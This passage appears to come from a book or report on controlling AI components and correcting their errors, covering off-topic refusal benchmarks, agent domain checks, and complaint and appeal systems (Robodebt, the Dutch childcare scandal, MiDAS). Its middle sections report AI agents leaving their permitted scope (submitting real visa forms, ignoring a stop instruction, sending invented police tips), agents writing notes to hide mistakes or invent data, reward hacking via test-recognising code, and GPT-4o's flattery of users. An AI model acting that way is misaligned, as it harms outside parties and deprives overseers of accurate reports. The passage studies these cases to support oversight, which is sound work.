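*Limits on tools and data* are enforced by ordinary software. If the assistant's database account can open only the policy of the customer who has logged in, no wording of a request will make it reveal another customer's. Where they apply, these limits are the strongest of the five controls, but they restrict only what the model can reach and do, so they cannot stop bad advice. They also have to be set up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer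 systems after a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic has also added a classifier that can block an agent's action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

*Approval by a person* suits actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It works only if there are few such actions. A claims handler who spends one minute on each of 400 approvals a day needs almost seven hours, and will be tempted to approve them without checking.

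Controls outside the model, such as the database permissions, also have the advantage of staying the same when the developer releases a new version. The system prompt and the trained refusals may work differently in the new version, so the insurer has to test them again.

### How well models refuse off-topic requests

Lei and colleagues tested the two controls inside the model. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper, and gave each one three kinds of question. ChatGPT-5 generated the on-topic questions, and three people checked them. The off-topic questions were 3,351 exam questions on factual subjects. The *disguised* questions were the same exam questions, reworded by another language model to look like requests that assistant should handle. For example, a disguised question for the medical scheduler might present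 a chemistry problem as something a patient needs solved before an appointment.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for on-topic questions and the average refusal rate for the other two kinds. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. The table shows some of the English results as percentages.

| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Overall score |
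|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 98 | 63 | 89 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73 | 100 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99 | 99 | 29 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 8 | 78 | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100 | 70 | 4 | 54 |

The best two models did well, and most of the others failed on disguised questions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are more useful for showing how much models differ than for judging current ones. Companies that use a small, cheap model for their assistant are probably still most at risk of these failures, since the small models in each family usually did worse.

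The overall score can mislead a company choosing a model. Of the twelve models from the six open families that *OffTopicEval* compared, Mistral's 24B model scored best, but it refused 27% of legitimate questions. With the insurer's 10,000 messages a day, it would turn away about 2,600 customers, compared with about 20 for Claude Opus 4.1.

The questions are also easier to classify than real ones. The off-topic set includes multiple-choice physics exam questions, which customers don't ask an insurance assistant, and the on-topic set includes only questions that all three checkers agreed on. Confiance AI similarly selected clear images for its weld challenge. The hard cases for an insurer are neither clearly on-topic nor clearly off-topic, such as a customer who asks whether damp in the bedroom could be causing a child's cough.

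One experiment supports the claim that an off-topic answer is a sign of wider problems. Once the human-resources assistant had answered a disguised question, the researchers asked it further off-topic questions in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 69% of disguised questions to 3%, and Mistral's fell from 93% to 29%. This shows that one lapse makes further lapses of the same kind more likely, though not that it weakens refusals of dangerous requests. It is a good reason to end a conversation after a lapse, or to have an outside classifier judge each message on its own.

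Lei and colleagues also report that models that reason at length before answering are easier to lead off topic. Their figures support this only for plain questions. Across the seven sizes of Qwen-3 that they tested with and without reasoning, reasoning reduced the average refusal rate for plain off-topic questions from 70% to 50%. For disguised questions, the average rose from 17% to 23%, because large improvements in two models outweighed large declines in three.

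Some models kept to their task much better when the researchers added a sentence after each user's message telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. With this sentence, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of on-topic ones. But the same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject 43% of on-topic questions, up from 3%, and Mistral's model rejected 81% of on-topic questions in Hindi. A company that adopts such a fix has to test it on its own model and in each language its customers use.

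### Questions that have no answer

A question can be on topic and still be unanswerable. If a customer asks whether the insurer will pay for a leak but leaves out when it began, the assistant should ask for the date or abstain from answering. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets of unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Additional training in reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the main focus of that training.

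*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but do not explicitly refuse to answer the unsolvable ones. If this holds, a monitor that reads a model's internal activity could withhold the answer when the model does not.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucinations to the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses ranks above an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. OpenAI illustrated this with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its model o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini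 abstained on 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if one point were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

They propose that a test should state how confident a model must be before it answers and set the penalty for wrong answers to match, which applies Chow's rule to an exam. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer.

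The argument shows that the usual scoring gives developers a reason to train models to guess, but it is weaker at explaining how much guessing the scoring causes. The *AbstentionBench* result is consistent with the argument, since reasoning training typically rewards correct final answers but not abstaining. Changing public benchmarks would help only if developers also changed the rewards they use in training.

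### A domain check for agents

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a database, over many steps to complete a task. Its domain of use has to cover actions and circumstances as well as topics. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating agents, explains that this is hard to write down because goals such as "escalate appropriately" or "use tools safely" are incomplete, depend on context and apply over a whole sequence of steps. The review recommends *bounded-autonomy contracts*, which specify how far an agent may act alone, together with constraints that software enforces while the agent runs.

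*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for keeping language-model agents within their task. Its example is a care-home robot run by a language model. A caregiver asks the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

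- The *plan check* runs before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, enters a room during a rest period or passes through a bathroom with the cameras on.
- The *domain check* uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the present conditions. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the check removes that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still within the domain, so the check imposes a speed limit.
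- The *execution check* runs continuously while the robot moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm when it hands over a glass.

Each check relies on a guarantee from the one before it. Later stages also report problems to earlier ones. For example, when the robot finds that someone has rearranged the furniture in Room 18, the plan goes back for revision.

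The domain check is based on the operational design domain (ODD) used in driving, with added conditions about authority and social rules, such as who may enter a room. Its result is yes or no, so it is easy to audit. It also sets how much freedom the agent has within the domain, including which tools it may use and how many steps it may take before a checkpoint. If the conditions are not met, the fallback restricts the plan or hands control to a person.

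Bensalem and colleagues claim that any single-layer design is "categorically insufficient", because each check needs information that becomes available at a different time. A filter that reads only the caregiver's request cannot detect that Room 15 is closed. This argument is convincing for robots, but it is less clear that three layers is the right number for an agent that only fills in web forms, where the conditions and the action can often be checked at the same time. The paper includes no experiment. It cites a benchmark in which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, but describes this result as consistent with its argument, not as proof.

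The design also comes with a calculation. If the three checks succeed with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all three succeed is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

With invented values of 99%, 98% and 99%, this gives 96%, so an agent that does 1,000 tasks could fail on about 40. In the earlier example of a component and its guard, harm required both to fail, so adding the guard reduced the failure rate. Here each check covers different hazards, so the failure rates add up, and improving one check cannot make up for a weak one.

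The paper gives a second formula, meant to be more precise, that adds the probabilities that each pair of checks fails together. As printed, it can overstate safety because it doesn't then subtract the probability that all three checks fail at once. Suppose all three use the same language model and fail together on the same 1% of tasks. The true safety is 99%. The simple formula gives a cautious 97%, but the second adds 1% for each of the three pairs and reaches 100%. The error matters because a shared model is one of the main difficulties that Bensalem and colleagues identify. They suggest using different language models in different layers, though these tend to learn from similar data, and basing the execution check on a physical model of the robot.

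The probabilities are also hard to estimate because the same instruction can produce different plans on different runs, each step depends on earlier ones, and the operator must measure everything again whenever the developer replaces the model.

### When the permitted route is blocked

An agent is most likely to leave its scope when it cannot finish the task within it. *ScopeBench* (2026) measures this with 30 computer-security tasks. In each, the agent has to find a piece of text hidden outside the area that the instructions allow, so an agent that respects its limits must fail. Eight models attempted each task once without limits, to measure their ability, and once with limits. A separate AI judge then read the full record of each run.

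Depending on the model, agents crossed the boundary in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. Models of very similar ability differed significantly, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will keep to its limits better or worse. The judge also found 331 violations in runs where the agent never submitted the hidden text, which a test that counted only successful break-ins would have missed. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, where a permitted route usually exists, but they are a fair guide to what an agent does when no such route is available.

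In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a real case of this kind from its tests of whether Claude could fill in web forms. One model was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form, but the practice version failed to load or had closed, and the model submitted the real form instead (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). A State Department official separately confirmed that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website, according to *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (PJ Media, 2026). The two accounts probably describe the same incident, but this is unconfirmed because Anthropic did not name the agency behind the practice form.

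HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports that the applications were incomplete and that the department processed none of them. PJ Media dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while HuffPost dates all of them to 2026.

In a separate test, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In another run, a model sent invented information to the police through a tip form, and only the receiving site's spam filter caught it.

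The instruction to stop before submitting was in the prompt, and the model could fail to follow it. An approval step in the browser software would have held the form until a person confirmed it. For the practice form, a simpler safeguard would have been enough: software that let the agent reach only the practice site's address. When the page failed to load, the agent would have been left with an error message.

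Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all internal tests until it can show that its safeguards work reliably, and has changed its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions. The Tribune reports that these tools blocked all the disclosed cases when Anthropic replayed them. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew about those cases when it tested the tools. The company is also fixing or removing training tasks that rewarded models for working around restrictions, and acknowledges that training alone may not be enough.

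### Whether the component reports its own failures

If the model had reported that the practice form would not load, the testers could have repaired it. An agent's own report matters more than a classifier's confidence score because the agent's user often sees only the final message. Someone who asks for an analysis of five files and receives a tidy summary has no reason to suspect that one file was missing.

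OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether its GPT-6.2 models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that prevent them from finishing a task. The November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to the system prompt of Codex, its coding agent. Companies that use the models outside Codex will probably need to write and test similar instructions.

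Results from such tests may not carry over exactly to real use, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how a test works respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

In long tasks, agents periodically summarise their work so that they can continue from the summary, and these summaries are another source of evidence. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI found instructions to hide mistakes in some summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, an agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. In another, an agent noticed that some sources did not match their labels and told itself not to mention the mismatch.

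OpenAI's monitor detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it checked during GPT-5.6 Sol's training and in 0.27% during GPT-6 Astra's. These figures cover only what the monitor could recognise, so they would not include an agent that omits a problem without writing itself a note. The GPT-6.2 results show that such omissions can increase from one model to the next.

Developers can also train models to report their faults. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 write a confession after each answer, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and stating whether it had followed them. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and kept this reward separate from the reward for the answer.

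Suppose a model passes a coding exercise by writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. If the program fools the grader, the model keeps its reward for the answer even if it confesses the trick, and it earns a further reward for confessing. If confessing reduced the reward for the answer, training would teach the model to hide the trick. Aviation authorities use similar reasoning when they protect pilots who report their own errors.

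In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. When it had lied or cut corners in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. The method does not prevent misbehaviour, and it cannot reveal mistakes the model has not detected, such as a tumour it overlooked in a chest X-ray.

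An operator can check an agent's report against a record that the agent does not write. The software that runs the agent's tools can log every failed page load, missing file and refused permission. A simple program can then compare the log with the agent's final message and flag any obstacle it omits. Anthropic found most of its cases in a similar way, through a review of transcripts that its staff began in July, according to a company statement quoted by PJ Media.

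## Complaints and appeals by the people affected

An agent's log can record that a web page failed to load, but it won't show that a city has stopped a benefit for someone who was entitled to it. The city's records look the same whether the decision was right or wrong. The person who lost the money usually knows when it was wrong, and a complaint or appeal can both correct that person's case and reveal an error that the guard missed.

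Suppose a city uses an AI component to compare housing-benefit claims with payroll data. The component matches a cleaner to the payroll record of another man with the same name and wrongly flags his income as too high, so the city stops his payments. His complaint has to get through six steps, and he can drop out at any of them.

### From a wrong decision to a record of it

He first needs to be told that an AI component was involved. If the city's letter gives only the result, he will probably assume that an official read his file and that the mistake is his own. Dobbe describes SyRI, a Dutch system that built risk profiles to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A court in The Hague ruled it unlawful in 2020 because the legislation did not disclose which facts could justify classing someone as a higher risk. There was also no requirement to tell residents that the system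 had flagged them.

The reasons come next, and they have to include the facts the component used and where those facts came from. The cleaner can see the mistake at once if he reads "wages of €2,400 from a haulage firm in May", but "income too high" would leave him guessing. A description of the matching algorithm would help him much less, though it might help a lawyer who suspects that the city has mixed up many other people.

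To file a complaint, a person needs a deadline they can meet, a channel they use and enough money to live on in the meantime. Most people probably drop out at this stage. In Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans have, insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the refusals, although insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. The figures cover refusals by staff as well as by software, so they are evidence of how rarely people appeal, but of little use for judging any AI component.

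Someone with the information and authority to reach a different result then has to review the case. Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers went to court in Amsterdam. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a 2026 article on the news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the court found for three of them that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers, and had not shown that its reviewers had the knowledge or power to change the outcome. If the cleaner's reviewer sees only the false payroll match, the reviewer will confirm it.

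To correct the outcome, the city has to restart his payments, pay the arrears and cancel any penalty. It also has to repair the match, or the component will stop his benefit again next month. If the city has already passed the wrong income to a debt collector, it has to send the correction there too.

Finally, the reviewer has to record what caused the error. If the entry reads "matched to another person of the same name" rather than just "appeal granted", analysts can group the case with similar ones and look for other affected people who never complained.

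### What the law provides in December 2026

Several laws cover parts of the complaints and appeals process. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main law on personal data, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

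| Rule | What an affected person gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review of some fully automated decisions, and the right to contest them | In force since 2018; amendments under discussion |
| AI Act, Article 85 | The right to complain to a supervisory authority | Applies since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's part in a decision | Applies since August 2026, but depends on rules that start in December 2027 |
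| DSA, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Reasons, an internal appeal and an outside dispute body | Fully in force since February 2024 |
| Canada's directive | Notice, an explanation and information about recourse | In force since 2019, with later amendments |
| NIST framework | No enforceable right | Published in January 2023; voluntary |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automated decision, as is often the case with public benefits, that law must provide the safeguards. The cleaner's protection would therefore depend on the quality of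 the safeguards in his country's law.

Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a city whose officials sign every refusal can argue that it does not apply. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, when it held that a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, reported by netzpolitik.org, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to four past workplace cases. Under the proposed rules, a company could resist a worker's request for personal data on the grounds that the worker wanted it as evidence in an employment dispute. Uber could also have argued that automated fraud detection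 was necessary even though a person could have done the job. A court might still have rejected both arguments, but the drivers would have had a harder case.

National governments have been less enthusiastic about this part of the package. According to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, an early compromise draft dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their common position on 21 October. Talks can begin only after the European Parliament has adopted its own position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

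Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the authority that supervises the system. The authority takes complaints into account in its supervision, according to the amended text in *Remedies and penalties*, but it does not have to decide whether the cleaner should get his money back. The Commission's AI Office has its own complaint form, which requires complainants to give their names. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the form covers only systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The cleaner would have to go to a national authority.

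*Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision that seriously affects them on a high-risk AI system. It has applied since 2 August 2026. But *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the EU has postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for areas such as employment and access to essential services. According to the amended *Article 113*, the postponed parts include the section that defines which systems are high-risk and the duty to tell people that such a system is helping to make decisions about them. So it is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027, and a person who could use it might never learn that a high-risk system was involved.

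The DSA covers more of the six steps than the other rules. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why, and whether it used automated means to find the post or to decide on it. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not settle the complaint by automated means alone. After that, the user can go to a certified outside body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. Small platforms are exempt from the appeal rules.

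Canada's directive requires federal departments to give notice of automated decisions, explain them and tell people how to challenge them. It sorts systems into four levels of impact, and for the top two a person must make the final decision. Departments also complete a questionnaire about each system, in which they state whether they will log the cases where staff override it. Such a log is close to the record needed in the cleaner's case. But the directive doesn't set up an appeal body, so people have to use existing appeals.

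The NIST framework asks organisations to set up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and to include the results in their evaluations of the system. It also asks for plans covering appeals and overrides after launch. On paper, this connects appeals to the record better than most of the laws do, but the cleaner could not enforce any of it.

### Three failures

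The Dutch tax office, which also pays childcare benefits, began using a self-learning model in 2013 to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Separately, a fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of whole groups of their customers. The office could reclaim a full year's benefit over a small mistake or a missed payment, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Dobbe reports that the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and that many had to sell their homes or cars. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

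The first complaints came from customers of an agency in Eindhoven, who lost their benefits in 2014. The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 that the tax office had treated 232 families disproportionately harshly. Parents who went to court mostly lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the strict repayment rule until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

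The complaints showed early that the treatment was unjust. They did not expose the model, because nobody had told parents that it existed. The data protection authority exposed it in 2020, when it found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. Dobbe concludes that AI systems played a central role in the harm, but it is hard to say how large that role was, because the Eindhoven families came under suspicion through the investigation of their agency, and the repayment rule would have ruined families however the office had selected them.

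Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in earnest in July 2016, used no machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then earns nothing and receives benefits in the second half. Averaging gives the student an income of A$500 in every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the student appears to have been overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and gets a demand for A$2,600. To disprove the debt, people had to find payslips that were often several years old.

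In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in four more cases that year. The government did not appeal any of these decisions, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other people with debts did not hear of them. An ombudsman's report in April 2017 criticised the letters and poor support but did not question whether averaging was lawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before the Federal Court declared the debt of one claimant, Deanna Amato, invalid. In 2021 the same court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

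Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS software in October 2013. The software compared claims with employers' records and treated many discrepancies as fraud. It sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and if the person didn't reply within ten days, it could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was four times the benefit, plus interest. People then had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only later, when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

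Lawyers who had collected such cases sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making automatic findings later that year. It then reviewed 62,784 fraud findings, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the software alone were wrong. Critics often quote a figure of 93%, but it comes from an earlier batch of 22,427. Of the 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part, 44% were wrong. Staff involvement roughly halved the error rate, but it was still too high for staff review to be a good safeguard.

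### A municipal complaint channel in 2026

After the childcare scandal, Dutch public bodies began to publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) starts from one municipality's register and examines a tool called Avola. The tool applies written welfare law as a set of rules and recommends whether a person is eligible, but a caseworker makes the decision. The eight participants were municipal staff, employees of a municipal ombudsman and members of civil-society organisations. In workshops, six of them mapped everyone and everything involved in controlling the tool, and the researchers combined the maps to look for ways the tool could do harm.

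The register gave information about complaints, but a civil-society participant could not tell from it how the municipality would handle one in practice. According to an interview, the municipality passes each complaint to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible for the case. This may be quick, but the person who accepted a wrong recommendation can end up judging the complaint about it. The participant also pointed out that caseworkers might have to justify in writing any departure from the tool's advice, which would give them a reason to agree with it.

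The researchers then read the municipality's assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights, which is not in the public register. The form required error metrics, but the assessment contained none, and the answer given was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The municipality also shares incident reports with the tool's developer, but participants did not know whether these described individual cases or only technical faults. De Troya and colleagues conclude that staff may settle complaints one by one without anyone noticing a pattern, in which case nobody would ask the developer for a correction.

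The researchers inferred this possible failure from the maps and documents, and found no evidence of actual rights violations. With eight participants and one tool, the study cannot show how common the gap is. But the city adopted a register early and voluntarily let outsiders examine it, so other cities may well do worse.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Organisations that count appeals often publish the share that succeed. Readers may learn little from this figure, as an example with three invented cities shows. Each city makes 10,000 decisions and receives 250 appeals, 200 of them justified.

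| City | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Appeals | Decisions reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 5% | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| B | 5,000 | 50% | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| C | 5,000 | 50% | 250 | 10 | 4% |

Cities A and B have the same reversal rate, although B makes ten times as many mistakes. In City C, the reviewers apply the same faulty rule as the component, so they confirm most of its errors, much as the Council of State did before October 2019. City C therefore has the lowest reversal rate and would look like the best of the three to anyone who compared those rates.

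In general, let *e* be the error rate, *a* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, *b* the share of right decisions that people appeal, and *s* the share of appealed errors that reviewers correct. If reviewers never overturn a right decision, the reversal rate is

*s* × *a* × *e* ÷ (*a* × *e* + *b* × (1 − *e*))

For City B, *a* is 4%, *b* is 1% and *s* is 100%, which gives 0.02 ÷ 0.025, or 80%. A city that knows only its reversal rate cannot calculate *e*, because it also needs *a*, *b* and *s*.

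When the pandemic sent YouTube's human reviewers home in early 2020, the company relied more on automated removal and accepted that it would take down more videos by mistake. Removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. Appeals rose from 166,000 to about 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to nearly 50%.

Users appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, and people whose videos clearly broke the rules had less reason to appeal, so the success of about half the appeals doesn't mean that half of all removals were wrong. If the roughly 160,000 reinstatements were correct, at least 1.4% of all removals were wrong. The appeals don't give a useful upper limit, because many users with a good case may not have appealed.

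The change between the two quarters is more informative. Users appealed a similar share of removals in both (2.7% and 2.9%), so the doubling of the success rate probably reflects worse decisions. If neither the people appealing nor the standard of review has changed much, a rising reversal rate is a reason to investigate.

Figures from later stages of appeal cover an even more selective group of people. The European Commission reported that outside dispute bodies under the DSA reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The people who brought these disputes knew that such bodies existed and cared enough to use one.

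Measuring the error rate requires a random sample. If reviewers decide 400 randomly chosen cases again without seeing the original results, and reach a different decision in 40, the error rate is about 10%, give or take three percentage points. The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, separately from their appeal figures. In January 2025, Meta gave a rough estimate that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes.

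### Who should have to find the errors

Relying on appeals leaves the person who has just lost an income to find the organisation's mistake. Those with the least time, money or confidence are the most likely to give up, and the organisation keeps the money it wrongly withheld from them. In Robodebt, the government was legally required to prove each debt but in practice left people to disprove it. Appeals can also make a bad system look fair, because officials can answer any criticism by saying that everyone was free to appeal.

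The argument for appeals is that they uncover errors that nothing else would. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) defines dissent as deliberate feedback that is outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges what a system's designers had agreed on. The cleaner's complaint is this kind of feedback. His city may track how many claims it processes and how much money it saves, and a false match increases the recorded savings.

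The strict form of this argument is wrong, because some insiders knew about the problems. Government lawyers in Australia warned in 2014 that averaging did not appear to fit the law. In March 2017, months before the ombudsman's report, a legal adviser in the Dutch tax office wrote a memo recommending compensation for the Eindhoven parents, but it did not become public until 2020. Michigan's error rates came from a review of the whole caseload. A random sample would have revealed the problem sooner, without anyone having to appeal.

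But Michigan carried out its review only after people had complained and lawyers had sued, and the Australian and Dutch warnings changed nothing while they stayed inside the government. Officials can ignore a memo or never order a review of sample cases, but they find it harder to stop a claimant from going to a tribunal, a journalist or an ombudsman. This is a strong reason to keep individual appeals even where an organisation audits itself well, but a much weaker reason to correct errors only for people who appeal.

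Organisations can correct decisions for people who never appealed. Australia and Michigan both eventually repaid such people. If Carney's first ruling in March 2017 had obliged the government to recheck every debt calculated by averaging, Australia's scheme might have ended 32 months earlier. The GDPR also allows non-profit organisations to complain on a person's behalf, and de Troya and colleagues suggest designing registers for ombudsmen, journalists and civil-society groups, who can make more use of technical detail than most claimants. In the cleaner's case, the city could search for every claim that its component had matched by name alone, and resume those payments while it checked the matches.

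## Failure reports to developers and authorities

A failure report is meant to get a system fixed, whereas the cleaner complained to get his benefit back. The report can come from someone who lost nothing. In the invented hospital, the woman with the tumour may never learn that an AI component read her X-ray, but her doctor knows that it cleared an image that needed a second look. If the doctor tells the hospital's safety team, the team can change its own guard. Every other hospital using the same component remains exposed until the report reaches the manufacturer, or a regulator that can compare it with similar reports.

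### What people notice and monitors miss

Companies that run large online services detect most failures with automatic monitors. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, mainly engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

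Some of this gap probably arose because the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of service. Microsoft had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected in generative AI services, compared with 74 elsewhere.

Another part of the gap may last longer. A typical monitor raises an alarm when, for example, more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. In 14.5% of the serious incidents that the researchers studied in detail, the service returned an answer without an error, but the answer was poor or a content filter had wrongly blocked or passed text. Faulty graphics chips, for example, could make a model produce gibberish. Users often had to report these failures because they did not show up in the failure rate. The hospital's doctor is in the same position as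 those users, since the reader returned a well-formed "normal".

Human reports take more work to handle than automatic alerts. Engineers had to pass 14.3% of them to another team, compared with 9.3% of the incidents that monitors detected, because an automatic alert usually identifies the service at fault. But 11.0% of the monitors' alerts were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of the human reports.

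These figures come from one company and end before AI agents were in wide use. Half of the serious incidents were slow or unavailable services, which are a nuisance but seldom injure anyone. The 38.3% is a share of only the incidents that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show how many both people and monitors missed. Even so, it is good evidence that automatic monitoring alone would have missed many incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, add that the signs of a failure are often spread across a developer, a cloud provider and the companies that build on the model, and that none of these can see all the signs.

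### Reports from users

The easiest way for users to give feedback is through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that chatbots place under each answer. Rating an answer takes one click, and the developer can see the conversation that went wrong. But a rating measures whether the user liked the answer, and people often like answers that are bad for them.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Its tests and a small trial with users had gone well, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. After users posted examples of the flattery on social media, OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

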